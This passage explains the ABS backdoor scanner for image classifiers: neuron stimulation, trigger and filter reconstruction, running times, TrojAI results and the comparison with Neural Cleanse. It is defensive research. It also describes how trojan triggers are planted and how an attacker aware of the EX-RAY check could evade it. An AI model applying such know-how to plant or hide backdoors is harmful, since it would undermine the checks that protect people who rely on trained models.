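The gap can also be small for a compromised neuron. If two backdoors with different target labels use the same neuron, stimulating it may raise both labels by similar amounts. The same could happen with one backdoor if the neuron also represents an ordinary feature of another class. ABS also changes only one neuron at a time, so it doesn't give high scores to neurons that have an effect only in combination.

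### How long stimulation takes

Without shortcuts, the scan needs one run for every combination of neuron, image and sample. With ten images and 20 samples per function, a layer with 64 channels needs 12,800 runs through the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues measured the times below on a server with eight graphics processors, using one image per label. NiN (Network in Network) is a small convolutional model.

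| Data set and model | Labels | Parameters | Stimulation time | Trigger reconstruction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 10 | 0.97 million | 35 s | 80 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 10 | 0.47 million | 40 s | 300 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 10 | 39 million | 120 s | 180 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 10 | 1.7 million | 270 s | 1,000 s |
| GTSRB, NiN | 43 | 0.97 million | 144 s | 90 s |
| ImageNet, VGG | 1,000 | 138 million | 4,320 s | 600 s |
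| VGG-Face, VGG | 2,622 | 145 million | 18,000 s | 300 s |

Running times range from 35 seconds to five hours. On the small models, reconstructing triggers usually takes longer than stimulation. On the two largest, stimulation takes most of the time, because ABS has to test every neuron but reconstructs triggers from only ten.

The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the computation required as proportional to the total number of neurons. The number of tests does grow in that proportion, but each test is usually slower in a larger network too. The number of parameters is a poor guide to running time. ResNet110 has less than a twentieth as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 VGG but takes more than twice as long.

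The running time also depends on the number of labels, since each label adds another image. NiN took about four times as long on GTSRB as on CIFAR-10, and GTSRB has about four times as many labels. The increase was smaller for the larger networks, at 2.5 times for VGG and 1.8 times for ResNet110.

Liu and colleagues attribute the long times on ImageNet and VGG-Face to the millions of neurons in those models. This explains why both are slow, but the two models have almost the same architecture, so it doesn't explain why VGG-Face took four times as long. VGG-Face has 2.6 times as many labels, which probably accounts for much of the difference, since each extra label adds an image to run and a logit to examine.

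Testing fewer neurons saves time, but the defender may skip the layer where the backdoor is easiest to see. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes ABS as stimulating only selected layers, because testing all of them could take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for a quick way to discard uninteresting neurons before stimulation begins.

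Dhonthi and colleagues' grouping method attempts this by skipping any channel that contains no representative position. For simpler networks, they merge each group into a single neuron and stimulate the resulting smaller network. They report that their tool was faster and more accurate than other methods in many of their tests. In *Improving neural network trojan detection via network abstraction*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, simplifying the network first reduced the stimulation time for only one model and left it unchanged for the others, but detection was at least as accurate as with ABS on every model. In the best case, the method found 59% more trojaned neurons.

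## Reconstructing a trigger from a suspect neuron

ABS searches for a change to the input image that drives a suspect neuron to the activation that changes the classifier's output, because setting that activation directly doesn't show whether any image could produce it. Any change it finds is also a candidate for the hidden trigger.

### Confounding

Neurons in the same layer all respond to the same image, so changing part of it usually changes many of their activations together. Liu and colleagues call this coupling "confounding". Suppose neurons α and β both detect vertical edges, and each has an activation equal to p, the amount of vertical edge in the image. The car logit is 3α − 4β. Stimulating α to 10 while β stays at 0 raises the logit by 30, but no image can produce those activations. Adding enough edges to raise α to 10 also raises β to 10, and the logit falls by 10.

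Now suppose an attacker trains a backdoor into α. Its activation becomes p + 10t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, while β still equals p. The trigger raises α by 10 without changing β, so the logit rises by 30, just as it does under stimulation. α has the same stimulation curve in both networks because the curve depends only on the weights after α, so distinguishing the networks requires a search over images.

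In the trojaned digit classifier described earlier, two neurons had similar stimulation curves, but real inputs raised the benign one only to 1.8 and the compromised one to 10.4. The 1.8 came from a clean image, and the benign neuron's curve shows no elevation at that value. This is good evidence that stimulation can reach activations that ordinary images don't. It is weaker evidence of confounding, since Liu and colleagues don't report which other neurons changed activation, and an image optimized to activate the benign neuron might have pushed it past 1.8.

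They expect less confounding in a compromised neuron because the trigger must be persistent. It has to work on a ship, a deer and a frog, so it must be able to move the neuron whatever the rest of the image does to the layer. This argument accounts for the content of the image but not for the trigger's effects on other neurons. A trigger could raise α and five other neurons every time and still work on every image.

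### The search

Like Neural Cleanse, ABS adjusts a pattern of colours, here called the trigger, and a mask. For an image x, the stamped image is

x′ = x ∘ (1 − mask) + trigger ∘ mask,

where ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel survives, and where it is 1 the trigger replaces it. Liu and colleagues describe the mask as made of zeros and ones, but their procedure starts it at random values and changes it in small steps, so it can take values in between. If a pixel has brightness 100, the trigger's value there is 200 and the mask is 0.25, the result is 125.

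Most later methods share this way of describing a trigger, as Tao (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, points out. The original ABS differs from Neural Cleanse in looking for a patch that activates a neuron, not one that produces a label. Its loss for pixel-space triggers, the quantity the search tries to make as small as possible, is

cost = w₁ · f₂ − w₂ · f₁ + w₃ · sum(mask).

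Here f₁ is the suspect neuron's activation on the stamped image, f₂ is the change in the other neurons of its layer, and sum(mask) is the size of the trigger. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. If the mask grows beyond a fixed bound, the loss also includes a large extra penalty, w_large · sum(mask). (A further term, which measures how similar the stamped image looks to the original, matters for photo filters.)

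The procedure for one candidate is short:

1. Start with the trigger equal to the original image and the mask at random values.
2. Stamp the image, run the model as far as the suspect neuron's layer, and compute the loss.
3. Work out how the loss would change with a small change to each value in the trigger and the mask.
4. Move every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

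trojanvision, the separate implementation, runs 1,000 rounds by default.

Each term prevents a different failure of the search. Without f₁, the loss includes no reward for activating the neuron, and an empty mask minimizes it. Without f₂, the search can violate the conditions of the stimulation test. In the edge example, it could raise α as easily by adding edges as by adding the trigger, although only the trigger forces the label. With f₂, raising α by 10 through edges also incurs a penalty for moving β by 10, which the trigger avoids.

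Without a penalty on its size, the mask could cover the whole image. The search could then paste a car over every image, and a benign model would correctly classify them all as "car". A small penalty may not prevent this, because a ReLU neuron's activation has no upper limit and a large enough increase can outweigh the penalty on a large mask. The extra penalty for exceeding the size bound is meant to discourage this.

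The f₂ term can also work against the defender. If the real trigger changes the activations of several neurons in the layer, f₂ penalizes a faithful reconstruction for its effect on every neuron except the suspect one. The search may then return only part of the trigger, or some other pattern that activates the suspect neuron with less effect on the rest.

### Where the printed loss departs from its purpose

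Liu and colleagues say they want to minimize the activation changes of the other neurons, but the formula in their algorithm adds up signed differences. If the stamp raises one neighbour's activation by 30 and lowers another's by 30, f₂ is zero, whereas the absolute differences would add up to 60. Lowering every neighbour's activation makes f₂ negative, which reduces the loss. The search can't change the neighbours' activations on the clean image, so minimizing f₂ as printed means minimizing total activation in the rest of the layer. Keeping the neighbours unchanged would require absolute or squared differences.

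A second gap is that the loss pushes the activation as high as possible, while the stated aim of the search is to bring the neuron into the range that stimulation found to favour the label. In the earlier worked example, the model predicted "car" only when α was between 5.25 and 13.5. A trigger that pushed α to 30 would score very well on f₁ but leave the prediction at "airplane". This doesn't matter if the label's logit keeps rising with the activation, as it often does near the output, but it could make ABS miss a backdoor shaped like the narrow ridge that Liu and colleagues use to explain the method.

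Stimulation gives the trigger search a neuron and a suspected label, but not a target value. A failed search doesn't prove that no trigger exists, since gradient descent can get stuck on a poor solution.

### Testing the reconstructed trigger

The defender next checks whether the trigger works on images not used to build it. ABS uses 30% of the available images for the search and the remaining 70% for the test. The score is the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger (REASR), which is the share of held-out benign images that the classifier assigns to the target label when the trigger is applied. If the trigger makes the classifier label six out of seven held-out images "car", the REASR is about 86%.

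With one image for each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, the search uses three images and the test uses seven. The REASR is therefore a coarse measure, since each test image changes it by 14 percentage points. The highest published REASR among benign CIFAR-10 models was 80% for two architectures and 60% for two others. Neither figure is possible with seven images, but both are possible with ten, so the published scores may include the images used in the search, which would tend to raise them.

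A high REASR still needs to be compared with a baseline, because some models are easy to fool. Liu and colleagues propose choosing 100 neurons at random and reconstructing a trigger from each to get a distribution of REASR scores. If a candidate's REASR is an outlier in that distribution, ABS declares the model trojaned. For example, a candidate at 95% would stand out if most random neurons yielded triggers that worked on 10% to 30% of images, but not if random neurons often reached 90%.

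This baseline is weak because ABS picks its ten candidates for their unusually strong effect on one label. Even in a benign model, the best of those ten will probably beat most random neurons, so part of the gap comes from the selection rather than a backdoor. If the defender had models known to be benign, their top candidates would be a fairer baseline.

It is also slow. At the speeds given earlier for ten candidates, testing 100 random neurons would add about 13 minutes on the small CIFAR-10 NiN model and almost three hours on ResNet110. Liu and colleagues mostly report raw REASR scores instead of final verdicts, because the verdicts depend on settings such as the outlier threshold. The program Liu released prints a model's highest REASR and saves pictures of any trigger that scores over 80%.

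Reconstruction separated the candidates as expected from confounding. In the CIFAR-10 NiN models, triggers built from compromised neurons raised those neurons' activations by up to 102 times, and the top logit rose from about 10 to 113. For the other candidates, the activation rose by at most 7.6 times and the logit from 9 to 18. The gap in activation was much narrower on the VGG face recogniser, at 26 times for compromised neurons and 17 for the others. But Liu and colleagues count a candidate as compromised because its trigger succeeded, so some difference between the groups was bound to appear.

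The reconstructed patches looked much like the real ones, though some appeared in a different part of the image. This happened in models that responded to the trigger anywhere in the image, so the position of the reconstructed patch depended only on the random starting mask.

Liu and colleagues also tried building one trigger from all of a model's compromised neurons, by replacing f₁ with the sum of their activations. On 15 NiN models, these triggers looked no better than those built from a single neuron, and both kinds had very high REASR. This supports using one neuron when one is enough. The test didn't cover cases where no single neuron yields a working trigger, because each of these neurons had already yielded one alone.

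### The size bound

Liu and colleagues list independence from trigger size as an advantage of ABS, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They trojaned CIFAR-10 models with triggers covering 2% to 25% of the image and scanned them with different bounds on the mask. The figures below are REASR scores for some of those bounds.

| Size of the trigger | 2% bound | 6% bound | 10% bound | 14% bound | 25% bound |
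|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14% | 13% | 33% | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| 19% | 15% | 58% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 65% | 75% | 100% |

With a 6% bound, ABS reconstructs a working trigger for every trigger size up to 10% of the image, presumably because part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. For the 14% trigger, the REASR drops to 33%. Factors other than size also matter, since the 14% trigger is harder to recover than the 19% one at every bound in the table except the largest. Still, the REASR is at least 85% whenever the bound is at least as large as the trigger.

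A defender who doesn't know the trigger's size could always set the bound at 25%, but benign models might then yield successful "triggers" much more often, making a REASR of 100% weaker evidence of a trojan. A quarter of a CIFAR-10 image is 256 pixels, or a 16 × 16 square, which is large enough to hold a recognisable deer's head. The experiment covers only trojaned models, so it doesn't measure how a 25% bound affects results on benign ones.

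Liu and colleagues used the 6% bound in all their other experiments, where most of the patches also covered about 6% of the image, so the bound happened to suit the attacks. A defender who copies the setting has good reason to trust the results for triggers up to roughly 10% of the image, but much less reason to trust them for larger triggers. Other implementations may have stricter defaults. The maximum trigger size in trojanvision is set to 16, which would be 1.6% of a CIFAR-10 image if the unit is pixels.

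### The weights in the loss

The weights appear to matter much less than the bound. On trojaned NiN models, Liu and colleagues varied w₂ from 0.000001 to 0.01 and w₃ from 0.5 to 5,000, and the average REASR stayed at 98%. Only the weight on image similarity, which they tested on filter triggers, made a difference. Raising it from its default of 10 to 100 cut the REASR to 25%, and raising it to 1,000 cut the REASR to 10%.

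The result for w₃ makes sense if the mask stays small mainly because of the hard bound. The result for w₂ is harder to interpret. By default, w₂ is 0.0001 and w₃ is 50. Taken literally, these values make the penalty for one fully masked pixel equal to the reward for raising the suspect neuron's activation by 500,000 units, so the search should erase the mask. Since it doesn't, probably either the program scales the terms in a way that the formula leaves out, or the paper has swapped the labels of w₁ and w₂.

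If the labels are swapped, the experiment varied the penalty on neighbouring neurons by a factor of 10,000 with no observed effect. That would suggest the penalty contributes little, which is awkward for a method that relies on it to handle confounding. Setting each weight to zero in turn would have shown whether each term matters, ideally on benign models too, because REASR on trojaned models can't show whether a term prevents false alarms.

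### The competition version

Liu's team later entered ABS in TrojAI and changed the loss. According to the notes Liu published with the code, the competition version still rewards activating the suspect neuron and also rewards raising the target label's logit. The notes list this change as one of several enhancements for better performance but include no comparison of results with and without it.

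The extra term fixes the overshooting problem. If pushing α past 13.5 makes the car logit fall below the airplane logit, the new loss discourages the search from going that far. The term also helps when raising the neuron's activation doesn't produce the label because other neurons have changed too. Suppose one patch raises the neuron by 50 and the label's logit by 5, while another raises the neuron by only 10 and the logit by 30. The original loss is lower for the first patch, but the new loss can be lower for the second, which is far more likely to change the prediction.

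The term is added because activating one suspect neuron does not always produce a working trigger. The original loss does not reward producing the label, so a high REASR is fairly strong evidence that the neuron can force it. Under the new loss, a high REASR is weaker evidence, because the patch may produce the label while barely using the neuron. To check whether the trigger depends on the neuron, a defender could stamp the trigger on an image, hold the neuron at its clean value, and see whether the prediction still changes.

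The route may not matter much for deciding whether a model is safe. The neuron still determines which label to try, which saves a lot of time on a model with 1,000 labels, and still steers the search towards one internal feature. The combined loss might even recover a trigger that also depends on other neurons, as long as stimulation had identified the right label. But giving the logit more weight makes ABS more like Neural Cleanse, whose search for the label alone sometimes produced wings and antlers instead of the trigger.

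Natural features of this kind help explain the false alarms in TrojAI. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing scanners could flag hundreds of benign models in rounds 2 to 4. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. They also found that models develop weaknesses without an attacker by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that someone could exploit these weaknesses much like a planted trigger.

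Their remedy is a check called EX-RAY, which runs after ABS has produced a trigger. Suppose the trigger makes the classifier label cats as birds. EX-RAY first finds the smallest set of channels in one layer whose activations, if exchanged between cat images and bird images, would swap the predictions. It then does the same for plain cat images and cat images with the trigger. Each channel gets a value from 0 (no exchange) to 1 (complete exchange). If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably just adding ordinary bird features, and EX-RAY dismisses it.

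EX-RAY measures the overlap by adding up the smaller of the two values for each channel and comparing the sum with the lower of the two sets' totals. Suppose the natural difference between cats and birds gives four channels the values 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the trigger gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0. The overlap is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and the lower total is 1.4, so this trigger looks natural. A trigger with the values 0, 0, 1 and 0.2 has no overlap and counts as evidence of a backdoor.

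The check removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms when applied to the output of ABS in rounds 2 to 4, but it increased the number of missed trojaned models by up to 30%. Liu, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the check could build a trigger from the target class's natural features.

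## Triggers that are image transformations

When a trigger is an image transformation, such as a photo filter, ABS has no patch to reconstruct. It keeps the same stimulation step but searches for a small filter instead.

### What counts as a feature-space trigger

A feature-space trigger is a transformation that changes pixels differently from image to image, so no fixed pattern describes it. A patch is a pixel-space trigger because a single pattern and mask describe it for every image, even though the amount it changes each pixel also varies between images. For example, a grey square brightens a dark pixel and darkens a light one.

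The made-up example below follows one pixel position in two images, with a brightness of 40 in the first and 200 in the second.

| Trigger | 40 becomes | 200 becomes | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with brightness 180 | 180 | 180 | Pixel-space |
| Fixed faint perturbation that adds 5 | 45 | 205 | Pixel-space |
| Filter that raises contrast around 120 by half | 0 | 240 | Feature-space |
| Learned change of style | Depends on the picture | Depends on the picture | Feature-space |

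Stamping can't do what the contrast filter does. It pulls both pixels towards the pattern's value, so they end up no further apart than the 160 levels they started with, while the filter puts them 240 apart. For a learned change of style, the attacker trains a second network to repaint photographs, and the same brightness might become lighter in a sky and darker in a face. (ABS partly catches one backdoor of this type, then misses it once the attacker has hardened it.)

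A trigger can cover the whole image without depending on what the image contains. For example, a faint picture blended over every photo is still a pixel-space trigger because the picture never changes. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) lists two complications of Instagram filters, that the change depends on the underlying image and that it alters every feature in it. The pixel changes made by WaNet, the warping attack, also depend on the image. Even if WaNet bends every image in the same way, *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows that the pixels that change most lie along the outlines of objects, and those outlines are different in every photo.

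### Why stimulation can notice a filter

Suppose a filter makes pictures black and white with a bluish cast, roughly as Gotham does. It replaces a pixel's red and green values with the average of its red, green and blue values, and its blue value with 1.2 times that average. A sea pixel of (40, 90, 140) becomes (90, 90, 108), so it gains red and loses blue. A deer fur pixel of (150, 110, 70) becomes (110, 110, 132), so it loses red and gains blue.

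The two changes go in opposite directions, but every pixel in both filtered pictures has equal red and green and a fifth more blue. Ordinary colour photos almost never look like that. The network can therefore learn to recognise the trigger by this property, and one of its neurons may come to respond to the property whatever the picture shows. Liu and colleagues explain filter backdoors this way, saying that the pixel changes vary but the model learns to extract a consistent pattern from them, which activates a compromised neuron. Stimulation sets the neuron's activation directly, so this step works the same whether a sticker or a filter would normally activate it. The argument still relies on the one-neuron assumption.

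Neural Cleanse has no equivalent step because it searches for a small patch from the start. Even with the full training set, it detected only 17% to 33% of the filter-trojaned CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models, depending on the architecture. Liu and colleagues tried to improve it by changing its settings. With one image per class, a higher learning rate raised detection of filter triggers on ResNet models from 17% to 67%, but lowered the share of benign models it cleared from 85% to 70%.

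### A filter with 36 weights

ABS needs a form of trigger flexible enough to imitate a photo filter but simple enough to optimize. It builds the filtered image as follows:

1. Take each pixel's red, green and blue values.
2. For each colour, add the largest, smallest and average values in a window around the pixel. This gives 12 numbers per pixel.
3. Multiply the 12 numbers by a matrix with 12 rows and 3 columns to get the new red, green and blue.
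4. Use the same matrix at every position in the image.

The search adjusts the matrix's 12 × 3 = 36 weights. By comparison, the colour pattern for a CIFAR-10 patch has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, excluding the mask. Liu and colleagues include the window statistics because many existing image transformations rely on them. The ABS code for CIFAR-10 uses a window of 12 × 12 pixels, about 14% of the image.

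A warm tint needs three non-zero weights, for example 1.2 from red to red, 1 from green to green and 0.7 from blue to blue. A contrast change needs six, two for each colour, because each new colour value is 1.5 times the old value minus 0.5 times the local average. If the local average is 100, a pixel at 140 rises to 160 and one at 60 falls to 40. The black-and-white filter above needs nine, because the new red and green values each use a third of every old colour, and the new blue value uses 0.4 of every old colour.

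The code makes the tint harder to express than this suggests. It first rescales each colour channel so that the data set's average value becomes zero, and the matrix has no constant term. A flat area of exactly average colour therefore becomes all zeros, and no choice of weights can change it. The search can partly compensate by adding a multiple of the local maximum minus the local minimum to red. That difference is positive wherever the picture has detail, so this warms most of the image. The contrast example isn't affected, because its weights of 1.5 and −0.5 add up to 1.

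Because the matrix uses the same weights at every position, it can't darken pixels based on where they are, such as darkening the corners but not the centre. It also can't move pixels, as a warp does.

The rest of the search is the same as for patches. The loss still includes the term meant to keep the other neurons in the layer unchanged, but this term suits filters poorly because a filter changes the input to nearly every neuron, whereas a patch can leave most of the image alone. The real trigger would therefore change those other neurons too, and the method can work only if the suspect neuron's effect outweighs all those changes.

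### Keeping the picture recognisable

A filter has no size to limit, so ABS needs another way to stop the search from destroying the image. It rewards a high SSIM score (structural similarity), which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 for identical images. SSIM compares small regions of two images. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for a region is

SSIM = [2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)] × [2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)],

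where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightnesses, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which measures whether the two regions get lighter and darker in the same places.

If a region has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, raising its contrast by half keeps the average at 100 and raises the standard deviation to 30. The covariance between the two versions is 600. The first factor is then 1 and the second is 1,200 / 1,300, so the score is 0.92. If the search replaced the region with an unrelated picture, the covariance and the score would both be near zero. SSIM therefore scores a filter much higher than a pasted object.

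But the real filter lowers the score too, which explains why the weight on SSIM matters so much. With the default weight of 10, the penalty for the contrast change above is about 0.8 higher than for leaving the image alone. With a weight of 1,000 it is 77 higher, while the reward for activating the neuron stays the same, so the search stays close to the original image. This fits the fall in REASR described earlier, to 25% at a weight of 100 and 10% at 1,000. A REASR of 10% may mean that the filter did nothing, since a tenth of a balanced set of CIFAR-10 images already belongs to the target label.

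The average REASR stayed at 98% at SSIM weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. This could mean that the transformation's 36 shared weights restrict it enough without much help from SSIM. It could also mean that low SSIM weights allow colour changes large enough to fool almost any model, which a test on trojaned models alone can't rule out.

### Results for Nashville and Gotham

Liu and colleagues trojaned 44 models with the two filters. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB they trained three models for each filter and architecture, poisoning 1%, 9% or 50% of the training data, and for ImageNet they trained one per filter. On the two smaller data sets, the models classified at least 98.7% of images as the target label on average when the real filters were applied, but accuracy on clean images fell by more than four percentage points for VGG on GTSRB.

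| Data set and model | REASR, Nashville | REASR, Gotham | Highest REASR of any benign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| GTSRB, NiN | 98% | 100% | 33% |
| GTSRB, VGG | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 100% | 98% | 53% |
| ImageNet, VGG | 100% | 90% | 20% |

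These scores are about as high as those for patches, so a single neuron and 36 weights were enough for these two filters. The benign column is less informative because Liu and colleagues don't report the patch search and filter search scores separately. The benign triggers they illustrate look like deer antlers, shapes that a shared colour matrix can't produce.

### Filters in the TrojAI rounds

TrojAI provided a much harder test. The U.S. standards agency, NIST, describes the second round's data in *image-classification-aug2020*, which lists five filters: Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster. The models classified artificial traffic signs on real road scenes, and a trigger could affect one class, two classes or all of them. *Ex-Ray* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper on symmetric feature differencing, reports how ABS's filter search performed on rounds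 2 to 4, with and without the EX-RAY check.

| Round | Trojaned models flagged by ABS | Clean models flagged by ABS | Trojaned models still flagged after EX-RAY | Clean models still flagged after EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 260 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 204 | 32 |
| 3 | 213 of 252 | 334 of 504 | 149 | 39 |
| 4 | 331 of 361 | 376 of 504 | 242 | 46 |

ABS flagged 85% to 94% of the filter-trojaned models, but also 53% to 75% of the clean ones. Its overall accuracy was 63%, 53% and 53%, lower than the 67%, 67% and 58% that would have come from calling every model clean. The settings were deliberately loose so that ABS would miss few trojaned models before EX-RAY removed false alarms. Adding EX-RAY raised the accuracy to between 81% and 87%, but the combined scan missed a quarter of the trojaned models in round 2 and about 40% in round 3.

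The filter search also raised more false alarms than the patch search, which flagged 218, 208 and 355 of the same clean models. This is surprising for a trigger with only 36 weights. The traffic signs may be part of the reason. In one model that Liu, Shen and colleagues illustrate, two classes differed strongly in whether the sign had a red or a white border. A change of colour could make a benign model classify one such sign as the other.

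Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on images with small worst-case changes so that such changes stop fooling it, didn't solve the problem. TrojAI's organisers added it in round 3 to suppress natural triggers, but the filter search then flagged a larger share of clean models. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* gives the largest change used in this training as 16 brightness levels out of 255. A photo filter can easily change pixels by more than that, so there was little reason to expect much protection. Round 4 made the problem worse by cutting the number of clean images per class from between 10 and 20 to between 2 and 5, because it is easier to find a filter that happens to work on so few images.

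In these experiments, the filtered image had to reach a minimum SSIM score. Liu, Shen and colleagues conclude that changing the minimum between 0.7 and 0.9 has only a small effect on performance. That is fair for accuracy in round 2, which fell from 87% to 84% as the minimum rose. But the number of trojaned models caught fell from 204 to 145, and false alarms fell from 32 to 4. The change in accuracy is small because the test had twice as many clean models as trojaned ones. In round 4, by contrast, the lowest minimum caught the fewest trojaned models.

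### When the filter doesn't fit

Liu and colleagues limit their claim to transformations that one layer can describe, and leave more complex ones to future work. Cheng and colleagues tested attacks near and beyond that limit. For each attack, they mixed 20 trojaned models with 20 clean ones, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Scanner | Patch that works on every class | Nashville | Toaster | WaNet |
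|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, patch search | 93% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter search | 80% | 90% | 60% | 55% |

They attribute the good result for Nashville to the filter simply changing the values in a colour channel, which a linear function can imitate. Not all filters fit this linear form, and Toaster evidently fits it poorly. The filter that ABS reconstructed for a WaNet model made the model assign the target label to only 20% of images, so ABS judged the model clean.

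ABS can fail in this way even when stimulation finds the compromised neuron. It confirms a neuron only by reconstructing a trigger from it, so it dismisses even a correctly ranked neuron if the real trigger is a warp and the search can only recolour. Cheng and colleagues don't report which neurons ABS ranked highly, so it's unclear which step failed. They do show that better reconstruction is possible, since scanners they built from ten captured examples of each attack reached 88% on Toaster and 95% on WaNet. However, a defender scanning a model before deployment normally has no such examples.

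The mismatch can also help the defender. Cheng and colleagues write that the filter search can't detect patch backdoors, yet they report 80% for it on ordinary patches in their table. A shared colour matrix can't draw a polygon in one place, but it can tint the whole picture with the polygon's colour, which may be enough to activate the same neuron. If so, ABS detected those models without recovering anything like the real trigger.

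When the type of trigger is unknown, defenders usually try several searches and flag the model if any succeeds. Cheng and colleagues argue that this works only when the defender knows what kinds of trigger to expect, as TrojAI's competitors did because the organisers announced the details before each round. Each added search also increases the chance of wrongly flagging a clean model. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* examines the final layer's weights instead of reconstructing a trigger, and reports high accuracy on TrojAI's filter models. Other methods still reconstruct a trigger but constrain the features instead of the pixels, for example by requiring triggered images to lie on a hyperplane in feature space.

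## How well the scan separates trojaned from clean models

ABS separated trojaned models from clean ones almost perfectly in its original evaluation. On the TrojAI models, which other people had built, it still caught most of the trojaned ones, but its patch search also flagged 39% to 70% of the clean ones. Much of the difference seems to come from features that work like triggers even though nobody planted them.

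### The original evaluation

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned models and 144 benign ones, covering seven architectures and six data sets. Most earlier defences had been tested on fewer than ten models. The team trained 170 of the trojaned models itself, using five patches, two perturbations and the two photo filters as triggers. Seven combinations of architecture and data set used the small images of CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. For each combination, the team trained three models per patch or filter, at different poisoning rates, and one model per perturbation. That makes 23 models per combination (7 × 3 + 2), or 161 in all. The remaining nine used ImageNet. The seven trojaned models the team didn't train came from earlier papers on attacks and defences.

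The team also trained 20 benign models per combination, each from different starting weights on a random 90% of the training data, and downloaded four more. ABS received one image per label. Each score below is a REASR, the share of held-out images that the model assigns to the target label when a reconstructed trigger is added.

| Data set and model | Trojaned models | REASR, by trigger | Benign models | Highest benign REASR |
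|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN and VGG | 46 | 90–100% | 40 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 and ResNet110 | 46 | 90–100% | 40 | 60% |
| GTSRB, NiN, VGG and ResNet110 | 69 | 93–100% | 60 | 65% |
| GTSRB, LeNet | 1 | 100% | 0 | – |
| ImageNet, VGG | 9 | 90–100% | 1 | 20% |
| VGG-Face, VGG | 2 | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Age groups, small convolutional network | 1 | 100% | 1 | 38% |
| U.S. traffic signs, Fast R-CNN | 3 | 77–98% | 1 | 5% |

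The lowest-scoring trojaned model, at 77%, is a network that finds and labels signs in large street scenes, with a picture of a bomb as the trigger. Liu and colleagues say that triggers are usually harder to reconstruct for this task than for plain classification. The benign version scored only 5%, so the two are easy to tell apart. The gap is narrowest for NiN and VGG on CIFAR-10, where the highest-scoring benign models came within ten points of some trojaned ones. But only two of the 20 benign VGG models reached 80%, and most were below 65%.

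These results are strong, but no single cut-off works for every row. A cut-off of 85% works for CIFAR-10 but misses the bomb, and lowering it to 75% to catch the bomb flags some benign CIFAR-10 models. A defender with one unfamiliar model therefore needs to know what benign models of that kind usually score. The experiment had 20 benign models for comparison in each small-image combination, but only one for each of the last four data sets in the table.

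The test also uses mostly small images, with 162 of the 177 trojaned models classifying images of 32 × 32 pixels. This weakness is common in the field. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tried on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST digits, against about 20% for the full 1,000-class ImageNet. In evaluating ABS, Liu and colleagues did report running times, scores on benign models and attacks designed to evade the scan, which Abad and colleagues often found missing from the papers they reviewed.

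### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse did much worse than ABS on the same models, but the published comparison uses two different measures. Liu and colleagues call both a detection rate. The Neural Cleanse figure is the share of trojaned models where the real target was among the labels it flagged, averaged over five runs. The ABS figure is the average REASR.

The detection rate and the average REASR can differ a lot. Suppose the cut-off is 85% and ABS scans ten trojaned models. It would detect all ten if each had a REASR of 90%, but none if each had a REASR of 80%. The table below covers pixel-space triggers, and its times are for one image per label.

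| Data set and model | ABS: average REASR | Neural Cleanse: models detected, one image per label | Neural Cleanse: models detected, full training set | ABS time | Neural Cleanse time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 98% | 22% | 67% | 115 s | 330 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 98% | 27% | 60% | 300 s | 820 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 100% | 7% | 73% | 340 s | 740 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 100% | 7% | 73% | 1,270 s | 1,370 s |
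| GTSRB, NiN | 100% | 22% | 78% | 234 s | 15,800 s |
| GTSRB, VGG | 99% | 22% | 60% | 560 s | 30,200 s |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 98% | 33% | 67% | 1,580 s | 50,400 s |
| GTSRB, LeNet (one model) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 220 s | 1,256 s |
| Age groups (one model) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 400 s | 417 s |
| ImageNet, VGG | 95% | Timed out | Timed out | 4,920 s | Timed out |
| VGG-Face, VGG | 100% | Timed out | Timed out | 18,300 s | Timed out |

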